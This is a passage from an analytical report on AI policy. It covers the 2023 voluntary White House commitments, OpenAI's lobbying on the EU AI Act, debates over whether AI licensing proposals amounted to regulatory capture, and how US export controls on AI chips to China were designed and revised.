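- **Labelling:** develop ways, such as watermarks, for people to recognise AI-generated audio and images.
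- **Public reporting:** publish the capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses of their models.
- **Research on harms:** study societal risks such as bias and invasion of privacy.
- **Beneficial uses:** build AI that helps with problems such as disease and climate change.

The first commitment resembled Altman's dangerous-capability tests but was weaker, because no agency set a pass mark and no company promised to withhold a model that did badly. The promises applied mainly to future models more powerful than existing ones such as GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulation on the same subjects took effect. The wording of the security commitment allowed Meta, which had published the weights of Llama 2 three days earlier, to continue publishing model weights.

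The commitments had little legal force. The Federal Trade Commission could arguably have treated a broken public promise as deception, but the commitments included no penalties or system of inspection. They were still useful to the White House, which got a public list of safety practices within months without needing Congress to act. Eight more companies, including IBM, signed in September.

On 26 July, four of the original seven companies announced the Frontier Model Forum to support safety research, identify good practices, share knowledge with governments and others, and promote beneficial uses. Members had to develop and deploy frontier models, take part in joint work, and show a commitment to safety, which the forum itself would judge. The forum could not fine a member or stop a release, but it let the largest developers jointly write practices that officials might later adopt as standards.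 Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

OpenAI had been less welcoming when a government was writing binding rules for products the company already sold. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, drew on documents the magazine obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. According to the documents, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022, worried that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as "high risk", which would have brought strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight.

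A Commission source told Perrigo that the company did not explain at the meeting what good regulation would look like. Its answer came in September, in a seven-page white paper for officials at the Commission and the Council, which represents member governments. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the model family from which ChatGPT later came, was not high-risk in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. The white paper asked for several changes:

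- Legislators should drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if it generated content that people could mistake for authentic human work. OpenAI thought the Act's labelling rules were enough.
- Companies should be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without first going through a long official assessment.
- Some uses in employment and education should escape the high-risk category, such as drafting a job description or writing exam questions for a teacher to check.

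OpenAI got much of what it asked for in the text that the European Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023. The text left out the amendment, as well as earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Instead, it created a category for "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large amounts of data, with a shorter list of duties that included assessing risks, preventing illegal content and disclosing the use of copyrighted training material. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now told Perrigo that a new exemption for AI that merely assists human decisions also closely matched OpenAI's wishes.

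Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, another campaign group, said, "They got what they asked for." That is true of several points, but the documents do not show that OpenAI caused the changes. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same general approach, with more staff and for longer. The white paper went to the Commission and the Council, but the Parliament wrote the text that left out the amendment. The Parliament had only adopted a negotiating position, so the companies and their critics still had six months of lobbying ahead.

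The dates also complicate the charge of hypocrisy. OpenAI sent the white paper before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, so it may have changed its mind in between. OpenAI told TIME that it had commented at the request of European policymakers, and that both the Act and its own public position had developed since. But Altman had not become much keener on the Act. In May 2023, on the same tour of world capitals where he called for global regulation, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with it. He withdrew the threat soon afterwards.

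The two positions can be reconciled, because in both places OpenAI wanted light rules for what it was selling and stricter ones for more dangerous systems that did not yet exist. A company that sincerely feared future models would probably ask for roughly this, but so would one that wanted to look responsible with little immediate burden. Leufer's criticism is harder to answer. The white paper described OpenAI's safety measures as industry-leading, and he complained that such companies refuse when legislators propose making those measures a legal minimum.

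### OpenAI's requests in 2025

In March 2025, two months after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. It asked for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures, and no longer asked for a licence. That relief would have required federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In return, companies would voluntarily work with the federal government and give it access to their models.

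Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. According to Fortune (2025), he said that staying ahead would take "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". When Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, asked about a European-style system in which the government approves AI in advance, Altman said it would be disastrous. A licence is a form of prior approval, so this nearly reversed his 2023 position, although Cruz was asking about a heavier system than Altman had proposed.

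OpenAI's position had changed more than the arguments had. In 2023, when Welch asked about the dangers of a new agency, Altman first answered that it might slow American industry and let China move faster. At the same hearing, Marcus warned about the cost of meeting different rules in Missouri and California. By 2025, these side remarks had become OpenAI's main arguments. By then the company had more to lose from regulation, and it was dealing with an administration that had no interest in licensing. The public record doesn't show which of these explains the change, but in either case OpenAI's support for licensing did not last once the political conditions that had made it attractive were gone.

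### Two studies of industry influence

Companies may also influence policy by shaping how officials think about AI, even without winning any particular request. Leach looked for this in 15 hours of testimony from the Senate subcommittee's six hearings. She sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then grouped passages by theme and wrote notes on recurring beliefs. She found three beliefs that industry witnesses often voiced and senators accepted.

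The first belief is that AI will bring tremendous benefits. Altman told the senators that OpenAI hoped to build tools that could help cure cancer, but admitted that current systems could not. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out the qualification. The second belief is that AI is inevitable, so trying to stop or slow it is pointless. The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, is that American companies are building technology that carries American values, and that heavy regulation would either help China or imitate it.

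Leach says that ten of sixteen participants represented industry, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses. She labels eight of them as tech industry and gives three more a mixed label, such as academia and tech industry, which makes 11. Two others, whom she describes as formerly of the industry, bring the total to 13, or 62%. Those 13 include Marcus and William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, who both came to criticise the companies. Only three of the 21 spoke for a frontier developer: Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Industry was well represented, but Leach's word "overwhelmingly" is too strong unless the industry's critics count as industry voices.

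Her method can show that witnesses and senators shared these beliefs, but not that the senators got them from the witnesses. In one of her examples, the senator even spoke before the witness. She quotes an Nvidia executive saying that the AI genie is out of the bottle and then notes that Booker used the same metaphor, but he used it at the first hearing in May, and the executive did not testify until the third. Stuart Russell, a leading safety advocate, made the most extravagant claim about benefits, valuing successful general AI at at least $14 quadrillion.

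Leach also argues that these beliefs served to justify weak regulation. Her evidence about Altman is selective. She quotes his wish to protect small companies and open-source developers as support for "unfettered" AI development, but in the same answer he proposed licensing the most powerful systems "in a very intense way". Graham and Hirono pushed IBM towards stronger regulation than it had asked for.

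In their study of generative AI, Khanal and colleagues argue more broadly that large technology companies now exert influence within and across all of Kingdon's streams, mainly to serve their own interests. They also describe a separate technology stream, in which the companies' control of the technology gives them power over policy. DataEthics.eu's *Big Tech Is Still Pulling the Strings in Politics* summarises their account of the problem stream, in which the companies fund and carry out AI research, own the platforms on which people discuss it, and have financial power over the news media. The companies can therefore affect which problems reach officials long before anyone drafts a bill.

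This explains why a company with an unfinished proposal might do better than a think tank with a polished one. But companies' activity in every stream doesn't prove that they changed the outcome in any of them. Khanal and colleagues describe their later notion of a super policy entrepreneur as an "ideal type", a deliberately simplified model that real companies will fit to different degrees. An August 2026 article from NUS, the Singapore university where study co-author Araz Taeihagh works, adds that Big Tech is not a single bloc and that public backlash can still block it. The disagreements of 2023 pose a more basic problem for the theory. If OpenAI, IBM and Meta were all powerful and wanted different laws, power alone cannot explain which of them got its way.

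## Were the licensing proposals an attempt at regulatory capture?

Free-market campaigners and AI ethics researchers agreed on little in 2023, but both accused the supporters of AI licensing of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve an industry instead of the public. Their concern about the likely effects was reasonable, because some versions of a licence would have protected the leading companies from competition. The evidence that anyone proposed licensing for that reason is much weaker. The 2023 policy window produced no licence, and most of the experts whom one research team interviewed soon afterwards were more worried that industry would get weak rules or none.

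### The theory of capture

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit, contrary to the common view that governments impose it to protect the public. The state can compel people to do things, which no company can, so companies have good reason to want its help. Stigler listed four kinds of help they might seek: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and price-fixing.

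Control over entry is the part of Stigler's theory of regulation that matters most for AI licensing. New firms can claim a share of a subsidy, but a barrier to entry keeps the profits with the firms already in the market. Stigler therefore expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. He noted that the US airline regulator had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

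His best example of a suspicious rule was a limit on truck loads. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Heavy trucks do damage roads, but the number of stations on the route doesn't affect the damage.

Stigler knew that industries do not get everything they want. Small firms, for instance, often do better in politics than in the market. When the US government gave refineries quotas for imported oil in 1959, the smallest got quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest got 3.8%. He also accepted that some rules hurt an industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey. An anniversary essay in ProMarket still lists his most famous line first among the weaknesses of his article, because the line claims too much.

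Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, refined the theory by arguing that regulators must balance several groups and so serve at least part of the public interest. He also saw that a worthwhile safety rule can favour large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of his examples. Established drug makers can much more easily afford the trials that the Food and Drug Administration requires than small innovators can, and the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking rules drove many smaller banks out of the market.

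Later economists studied how companies influence regulators. Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviews models in which a government relies on an agency to supervise a company that knows more about its own business than either of them. The company can use that advantage when it lobbies, and it can also offer officials jobs or pressure them. The problem was acute in AI, where officials depended heavily on developers to tell them what their AI systems could do.

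Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in a book chapter about it, and people have since used the phrase loosely. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) count a policy outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence produced it. By that standard, a rule that helps large companies is not capture if they did nothing to get it. Failed lobbying is not capture either, so a licensing proposal that never became law could be at most an attempt at capture.

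### Baptists and bootleggers

In the 1970s, the economist Bruce Yandle worked for the US government, reviewing proposed regulations. He expected companies to welcome his efforts to cut costs, but some were afraid that he would succeed. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this with an analogy to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support the laws because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close for the day. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, and the two groups don't have to conspire.

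Yandle added in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that bootleggers care more about a rule's details than its principle. They would not support a ban on drinking on Sundays, for example, because they want less competition, not less drinking. He suggested several clues that bootleggers have influenced a rule, including stricter standards for new plants than for existing ones, exemptions for products already on the market, and requirements to use a particular technology instead of achieving a result. His favourite case was a 1977 clean-air law that required new coal-fired power plants to install expensive scrubbers even if they burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated the law, as did interests tied to dirtier coal from the eastern United States.

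The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the theory of bootleggers and Baptists to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists were people who sincerely believed AI might destroy humanity, and his bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if the government protected a few approved AI companies from start-ups and open-source competitors. He suspected some of the Baptists were bootleggers too, because they earned their living by raising the alarm. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also cast AI safety advocates as the Baptists.

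Yandle's theory fits the 2023 coalitions because it doesn't require anyone to be lying. The theory cannot show whether licensing was a bad idea, since a rule can have bootleggers behind it and still be a good rule. The theory also applies to the opponents of regulation. Andreessen's firm invested in AI start-ups, and Wei and colleagues list him and the firm among those whose accusations of capture seemed to serve their own interests. Sincere believers in open software and investors who wanted fewer rules could support the same campaign for different reasons.

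### The accusation

The economic argument against licensing is that it is harder on small developers, because much of the cost of lawyers, security staff and safety tests is about the same whatever a company's size. In Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI ‘Licenses’* (2023), Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said that OpenAI and Google could use regulation to slow down rivals that lacked the money or legal resources to comply. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who studies present harms from AI, thought licensing would entrench existing monopolies "even further".

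Exempting small companies might lead a start-up to stay small to avoid the costs that come with success, according to Americans for Prosperity's *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI* (2023). Incumbents would then face less competition from the companies most likely to overtake them.

Licensing could be even worse for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A licence might require the developer to check customers' identities, watch for misuse or withdraw a dangerous model. The developer of an open-weight model cannot reliably do any of this once others have copies, however much it spends. Such conditions would give companies that sell access to closed models the kind of protection from substitutes that Stigler described.

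The accusation of self-interest was based mostly on financial and personal ties between AI companies and the safety movement's donors. Politico described these ties in October 2023 in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

- **OpenAI:** In 2016, Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, the software company run by Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz. The following year, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI.
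- **Anthropic:** Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in the company in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, held one of its four board seats. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once been the roommate of her brother Dario, the chief executive.
- **Advocates of licensing:** Open Philanthropy funded RAND, whose president, Jason Matheny, supported licensing and became an Anthropic trustee in September 2023. It also made a grant in 2020 for the work of Paul Scharre at the Center for a New American Security, who later advocated licensing.

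The strongest version of the accusation was that a donor with a stake in Anthropic had paid for the experts who recommended a rule that Anthropic could afford and smaller rivals could not. RAND's Jeff Alstott asked the recipients of his licensing plan to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the plan was unfinished. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a co-author of the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Congress would adopt the network's policies without knowing about the conflicts of interest.

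### The replies

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, answered critics by saying that licensing frontier models would create "unique hurdles and costs" for companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He said start-ups and independent researchers would gain an advantage because they were building less dangerous systems and could avoid the requirements. Venkatasubramanian disagreed, arguing that any limit on who could work on risky AI would put the current leaders in the best position. Both could be right, since the leaders might pay the most in the first year and still benefit later, when a smaller company tried to catch up with them.

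Levine also denied that money was the motive. The OpenAI payment was a grant for safety work and bought no shares, and Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz did, but he promised to put any profit into philanthropy. RAND called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee" and said its rules kept donors from influencing its analysis.

These answers address personal profit better than personal loyalty. People may favour a company because their friends run it, or because they trust it to be careful, without expecting to earn anything. Wei and colleagues list such relationships as a possible channel of influence, alongside shared group identity and deference to status. Under their definition, a relationship counts as capture only if it changes a policy.

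Anthropic's position is hard for the critics to explain. It had the closest ties to Open Philanthropy, but its co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". A network that existed to enrich Anthropic would presumably have backed a policy Anthropic wanted. OpenAI's request was also less definite than the headlines suggested. Altman's written testimony, quoted by Vice, asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements". Registering a model is a much smaller obstacle than getting permission to release it.

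Some opponents of central regulation doubt the accusation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central government regulator for AI, partly because of the risk of capture. But it concedes that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, and have more often turned existing rules to their advantage. According to the paper, such a regulator would face pressure from many other groups that AI might threaten, including schools, doctors, lawyers and media companies.

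### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows why both sides could sound convincing. Suppose a licence costs $5 million a year in fees, tests, security and legal work. If every developer needs one, a company with $1 billion in revenue spends 0.5% of it on the licence, while a company with $10 million spends 50%, which few small companies could survive.

If the licence applies only above a compute threshold, and the small company's models fall below it, the small company pays nothing and the large one still pays 0.5%. Levine had this situation in mind, and he was right that the burden then falls on the richest companies.

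The result changes again if a licensed company must be able to withdraw its model. A billion-dollar company that releases its best model openly can easily afford the $5 million, but it cannot withdraw the model. A small company that builds its products on that model loses access to later versions, even though it never needed a licence itself. A closed replacement at $2 million a year would take 20% of its revenue.

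| Company | Licence for every developer | Licence above a threshold | Threshold, and open release cannot qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion revenue, closed frontier model | 0.5% of revenue | 0.5% | 0.5%, with less competition |
| $10 million revenue, trains its own small models | 50% | Nothing | Nothing |
| $1 billion revenue, open-weight frontier model | 0.5% | 0.5% | Cannot release the model openly |
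| $10 million revenue, builds on that open model | Nothing | Nothing | 20%, for a replacement |

The threshold does not entirely remove the obstacle to growth. A company just below it would need to expect at least $5 million a year in extra profit from a larger model to justify crossing it. But if the training run costs $100 million, the licence adds only 5% to the first year's bill, and the cost of computing has already excluded most competitors. An economist interviewed by Wei and colleagues made much the same point, saying that the argument about barriers to entry did not apply to "billion-dollar training runs".

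But computing gets cheaper. If the same run later costs $10 million, the licence adds 50% to the cost, and a rule written for a few very large companies begins to cover ordinary ones. A regulator could raise the threshold, but it might then miss models that had become dangerous with less computation. Delay can also cost more than the fee, because a start-up has to pay its staff while it waits. Stigler cited a finding that federal reviews, including the delays, made natural gas sold across state lines 5 to 6% more expensive.

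### The Hawley–Blumenthal framework

The most prominent licensing plan in Congress was Blumenthal and Hawley's one-page framework of September 2023. It would have required licences for models like GPT-4 and for high-risk uses such as face recognition. Developers would also have had to manage risks, test models before release, control the quality of their data and report harmful incidents. An independent oversight body would have issued the licences and could have audited developers.

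The senators had evidently considered capture, because they wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff. They also wanted to let people sue AI companies for harm, and to make clear that Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for users' posts, did not protect AI companies. The rest of the outline covered export controls, transparency and protection for consumers and children.

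Yandle's clues do not point strongly to bootleggers here. Altman had wanted to license only later systems, which resembles the exemptions for existing products that Yandle warned about. But Blumenthal and Hawley would have licensed GPT-4, OpenAI's best product at the time, and exposed the company to lawsuits. Their plan could still have hurt small companies. It set no compute threshold, so a small face-recognition firm might have needed a licence however little computation it used. For that firm, the 50% in the example is the more relevant figure.

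Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, welcomed the framework at a hearing four days after its publication. Microsoft's proposal to license data centres was more self-serving, because the company already ran them on a large scale and a smaller cloud company might have struggled to qualify. Blumenthal's office would not tell Politico whether its Horizon fellow was working on the licensing plan. A spokesperson said the senator made his own decisions and put consumers ahead of industry.

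The divided Congress ended its term in January 2025 without enacting the framework, and licensing had got no further than an outline and some hearings. Blumenthal and Hawley tried again in September 2025 with a bill that would require the Energy Department to run a testing programme for advanced models.

### What studies of industry influence found

Most people who accused the industry of capture in 2023 meant that incumbents wanted strict rules to keep out competitors. Wei and colleagues found that experts generally had a different concern. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with people in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose models.

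Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce regulation that was too weak, or none. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition. One of those three interviewees doubted that developers were seeking barriers to competition yet, because they still had to make their products commercially successful. Most interviewees thought that industry had a lot of influence on US policy, through the channels that Wei and colleagues counted, but did not think that industry had already captured it.

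| Channel | Interviews out of 17 | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies and trade associations lobby, hold private meetings and host events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund or promote research that later influences officials |
| Information management | 9 | Companies choose what to reveal about their products |
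| Status | 7 | Officials defer to people they look up to |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence journalists and what they publish |

Some interviewees suggested reasons why a company might ask for regulation, and not all of these reasons assumed bad faith. One interviewee thought some companies genuinely cared about public safety. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company might want the law to require what it already did, so that it had no new costs and its competitors had to catch up. This second motive seems plausible for OpenAI and Microsoft, and it is more modest than a plan to create a monopoly.

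The counts measure how many interviews treated a channel as important, not how much it changed policy. The study is also connected to the dispute through its first author, Kevin Wei, who was affiliated with RAND, where both Matheny and Alstott worked. That is a reason to check its conclusion against evidence from researchers more hostile to the industry.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), sorted 27 mechanisms of capture into five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement (such as officials moving to companies), market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. Two researchers independently looked for these mechanisms in each of 100 news articles. They found 249 instances, and the most common categories were influence over knowledge and public debate, and evasion of the law.

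About half the articles contained an argument that companies or governments used to justify such behaviour. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape, in 15. Both are arguments for less regulation, so they fit what Wei's interviewees feared much better than they fit a campaign for licences.

The numbers are only a rough guide. On their first reading, the two researchers chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35, so they settled the differences by discussion. Experts had chosen 25 of the articles because they concerned capture. Lobbying appeared in 40% of those but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles that the team found by systematic search. The Reuters articles begin in October 2023, after Altman's testimony, and Birhane and colleagues say that their results cannot show whether any mechanism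 caused a policy. Their definition of capture is also broad enough to include a company ignoring copyright law, which may be wrong without capturing a regulator.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies can use talk of safety to avoid regulation. Companies present privacy tools, bias controls, evaluations and alignment techniques as protection for the public, but these can also influence which laws apply and who enforces them. Federated learning, for example, trains a model on users' own devices without collecting their raw data in one place, which may let a company argue that it falls outside some privacy rules. Safety evaluations can have a similar effect if officials accept a company's voluntary tests in place of binding ones. The voluntary White House commitments carried that risk, though they were meant to be temporary. Yew and Judge were both affiliated with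 the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a leading safety group, so this criticism did not come only from opponents of the safety movement.

Metcalf defends the original worry about capture in a 2025 paper in *AI & Society*. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, AI safety regulation is particularly vulnerable to capture because powerful incumbents can exploit it for economic or political advantage. The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson goes further in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He would usually avoid special laws for new technologies, because large technology companies have much to gain from influencing them while the costs are spread thinly across everyone else. He would rely mainly on general law, such as liability for harm and rules against fraud. This approach protects better against capture, but courts mostly act after someone has been hurt, and safety advocates wanted licensing because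 they thought some harms would be too large to fix afterwards.

### Motive, effect and outcome

Nobody has produced evidence that would settle the companies' motives, such as emails or board papers in which executives discuss licensing as a way to hold back competitors. Their public behaviour is ambiguous. Altman called for governments to regulate superhuman machine intelligence in a blog post in early 2015, before OpenAI existed and had rivals to exclude. But OpenAI lobbied in Brussels for lighter rules on products it was already selling, and in 2025 it stopped calling for licensing. That reversal makes Altman's concern look shallow, but it also counts against the theory that he wanted a barrier to entry, because a barrier would have been worth more by 2025, when OpenAI had a larger business to protect.

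The likely effect of a licence is easier to judge because it depends mainly on the design. A narrow licence with a high threshold would probably have had little effect on competition in 2023, when few companies could afford to train such models anyway. A licence required of every developer, or one unavailable for open-weight models, would have helped the incumbents considerably, whatever the intent. A better estimate would need a detailed bill, actual compliance costs and a count of the companies close to the threshold. Data on how many small firms left other industries after similar rules, as some banks did after Dodd-Frank, would also help.

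The 2023 debate did not produce a licensing requirement, so incumbents did not capture one. The remaining possibility is that they captured policy by keeping regulation weak. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes a "total reversal" in the federal government's attitude to regulation, and companies had lobbied for lighter rules. In a review of a book on capture by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, Philip Wallach notes their complaint that most people who allege capture never try to establish what caused the policy. Here that would mean comparing companies' requests with successive drafts, obtaining records of meetings and asking officials why they changed their minds. It would also mean showing that the government would otherwise have acted differently, which is difficult because Donald Trump had campaigned on a promise to repeal Biden's AI order.

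## What had national-security officials prepared?

National-security officials had their main AI policy in force before ChatGPT came out. On 7 October 2022, nearly eight weeks earlier, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the chips used to train advanced AI and of the machines that make those chips. The national-security coalition spent 2023 closing loopholes in this rule, while the other coalitions in Washington were still looking for someone to adopt their proposals.

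### The commission and the think tank

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise on AI and defence. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, chaired it, and Jason Matheny was a member while he was running CSET. *National Security Commission on AI Recommends Export Controls on Semiconductor Hardware* (Abdelhady, 2020) reported that the commission already wanted export controls on chipmaking equipment, preferably with the Netherlands and Japan. These controls require government permission to send listed goods or technology abroad.

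CSET was developing the technical case for the same policy. *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan, 2019) identified photolithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon, as a key constraint on China's ability to make advanced chips. Only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the essential machines, so a few governments acting together could cut off the supply.

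Two months later, Flynn (2020) compared the possible targets in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*. General-purpose AI software was a poor target because companies give most of it away online. Chipmaking equipment was the best target. American firms had 47% of the world market, Japanese firms 30% and Dutch firms 17%, and a single company built the most advanced photolithography machines, a few dozen a year at $116 million each.

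Flynn advised against broad controls on the chips themselves, which he called "not yet a promising target". If China could still buy the equipment, he argued, a ban on chips would just encourage it to make its own. His example was China's TaihuLight supercomputer. US controls stopped Intel from supplying its processors, so China used a domestic design, and the machine was the fastest in the world for two years.

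The NSCAI's final report, published in March 2021, took a similar position. Its chapter *Technology Protection* recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan normally refuse to license exports of advanced lithography machines to China. For high-end AI chips, it proposed only reporting requirements and controls on particular uses, to prevent human-rights abuses. The commission wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of its adversaries in microelectronics as a whole.

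### From Georgetown to the White House

The Biden administration then hired several of the people who had done this work. Matheny took senior technology posts at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2021. Tarun Chhabra, who had co-written a CSET paper on AI alliances, became the council's senior director for technology. Saif Khan, who had written the photolithography paper, joined its technology staff, as did Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor and CSET fellow.

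According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* traces the key work on the controls to several people who overlapped at CSET and the science office, including Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan. Transformer, an AI policy publication, gets most of its money from Open Philanthropy, which also funded CSET. Its article is less reliable on the rule's contents, because it wrongly lists model weights among the things the 2022 rule restricted.

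In a December 2024 interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Buchanan described a group including himself, Chhabra and Chris McGuire that had been thinking about AI's importance to competition with China (CSIS, *International AI Policy*, 2024). He said they concluded that computing power was central to AI and that the United States and its allies controlled most of the supply chain for it. Before joining the government, Buchanan had argued in *Foreign Affairs* that computing power mattered more than data. He credited the president and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, with listening to "a bunch of tech folks" before AI had everyone's attention.

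This is much better evidence of influence than a resemblance between two documents, because the research came first and some of the researchers were present when the government made the policy. But Buchanan was speaking in his last weeks in the job about a decision he was proud of, and the rule did not follow CSET's advice exactly. It restricted chips and equipment together, whereas Flynn had wanted to start with equipment and the commission had proposed only narrow controls on chips.

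Sullivan had also raised the goal in a September 2022 speech, quoted in CSIS's *A Seismic Shift*, saying that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that America needed "as large of a lead as possible". Some tightening would probably have happened without the CSET alumni, because Washington was already restricting chip exports to China in several ways when CSET mapped the controls in October 2020. The group probably contributed by making AI computing the target and working out how to restrict it.

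### How the 2022 rule worked

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces US export controls. Its Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send China any chip that met two tests:

- **Processing power:** Multiply the trillions of operations the chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. The result had to be 4,800 or more. A chip performing 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second would just reach it.
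- **Link speed:** The chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

The link-speed test was included because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and a fast chip with slow links spends much of its time waiting. Requiring both tests also left out many powerful gaming chips, which don't need such fast links to one another.

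The bureau would normally refuse a licence. The rule also covered chips that foreign companies made with American technology, and it required Americans to get permission before helping Chinese factories produce advanced chips. The main limits on equipment applied to factories making logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres or below, which include the most advanced processors.

The bureau said blanket restrictions were necessary because, under China's policy of "military-civil fusion", civilian technology companies support the armed forces. An American exporter could not reliably tell whether a chip sold to a Chinese company would end up in a weapons laboratory. This is a reasonable objection to the commission's narrower proposal, which depended on knowing how a buyer would use the chip.

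### Nvidia's Chinese chips and the 2023 revision

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could avoid the rule by selling chips that met only one of the two tests. Its A100 had a processing score of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Within about a month of the rule's announcement, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but a link speed of 400. It later sold a similarly modified version of its newer H100, called the H800.

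Slower links made training less efficient, but not enough for the government's purposes. The bureau concluded that such chips still provided "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models (Allen, 2025). By June 2023, according to Axios' *How the U.S. is trying to stay ahead of China in* (2023), the administration was considering broader restrictions, which it announced on 17 October.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) renamed the processing score "total processing performance" and clarified how to calculate it. The new definition of a restricted chip dropped the link-speed test, although the bureau wrote in one reply to commenters that it had kept the test. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its score was at least 4,800, or if its score was at least 1,600 and its "performance density" was at least 5.92.

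Performance density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a score of 2,400 and an area of 400 square millimetres has a density of 6, so the rule covers it even though its score is only half the main threshold. Without the density test, a buyer could replace one restricted chip with two smaller ones. The law firm Baker McKenzie says the changes were meant to counter this workaround. A lower tier covered chips with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could sometimes sell these to China after notifying the government.

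| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB per second) | Sale to China under the 2022 rule | Sale to China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence | No licence |

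Nvidia responded to the revision with the H20. Its score was just under the lower tier's 2,400, and its density was about 2.9, just under 3.2. It was much weaker than the H100 for training, but its fast memory made it useful for running trained models. In December 2024, the administration restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the type that AI chips use. A fixed threshold lets companies know what they may sell, but it also lets them design chips that fall just below it.

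### Why officials did not need Congress

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already let the Commerce Department decide which technologies needed an export licence. It also exempted the department from the usual duty to seek public comment on a draft rule first. The equipment controls took effect on the day of the announcement, and the chip controls two weeks later. Some companies complained that they had no time to prepare. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire equipment and stockpile parts.

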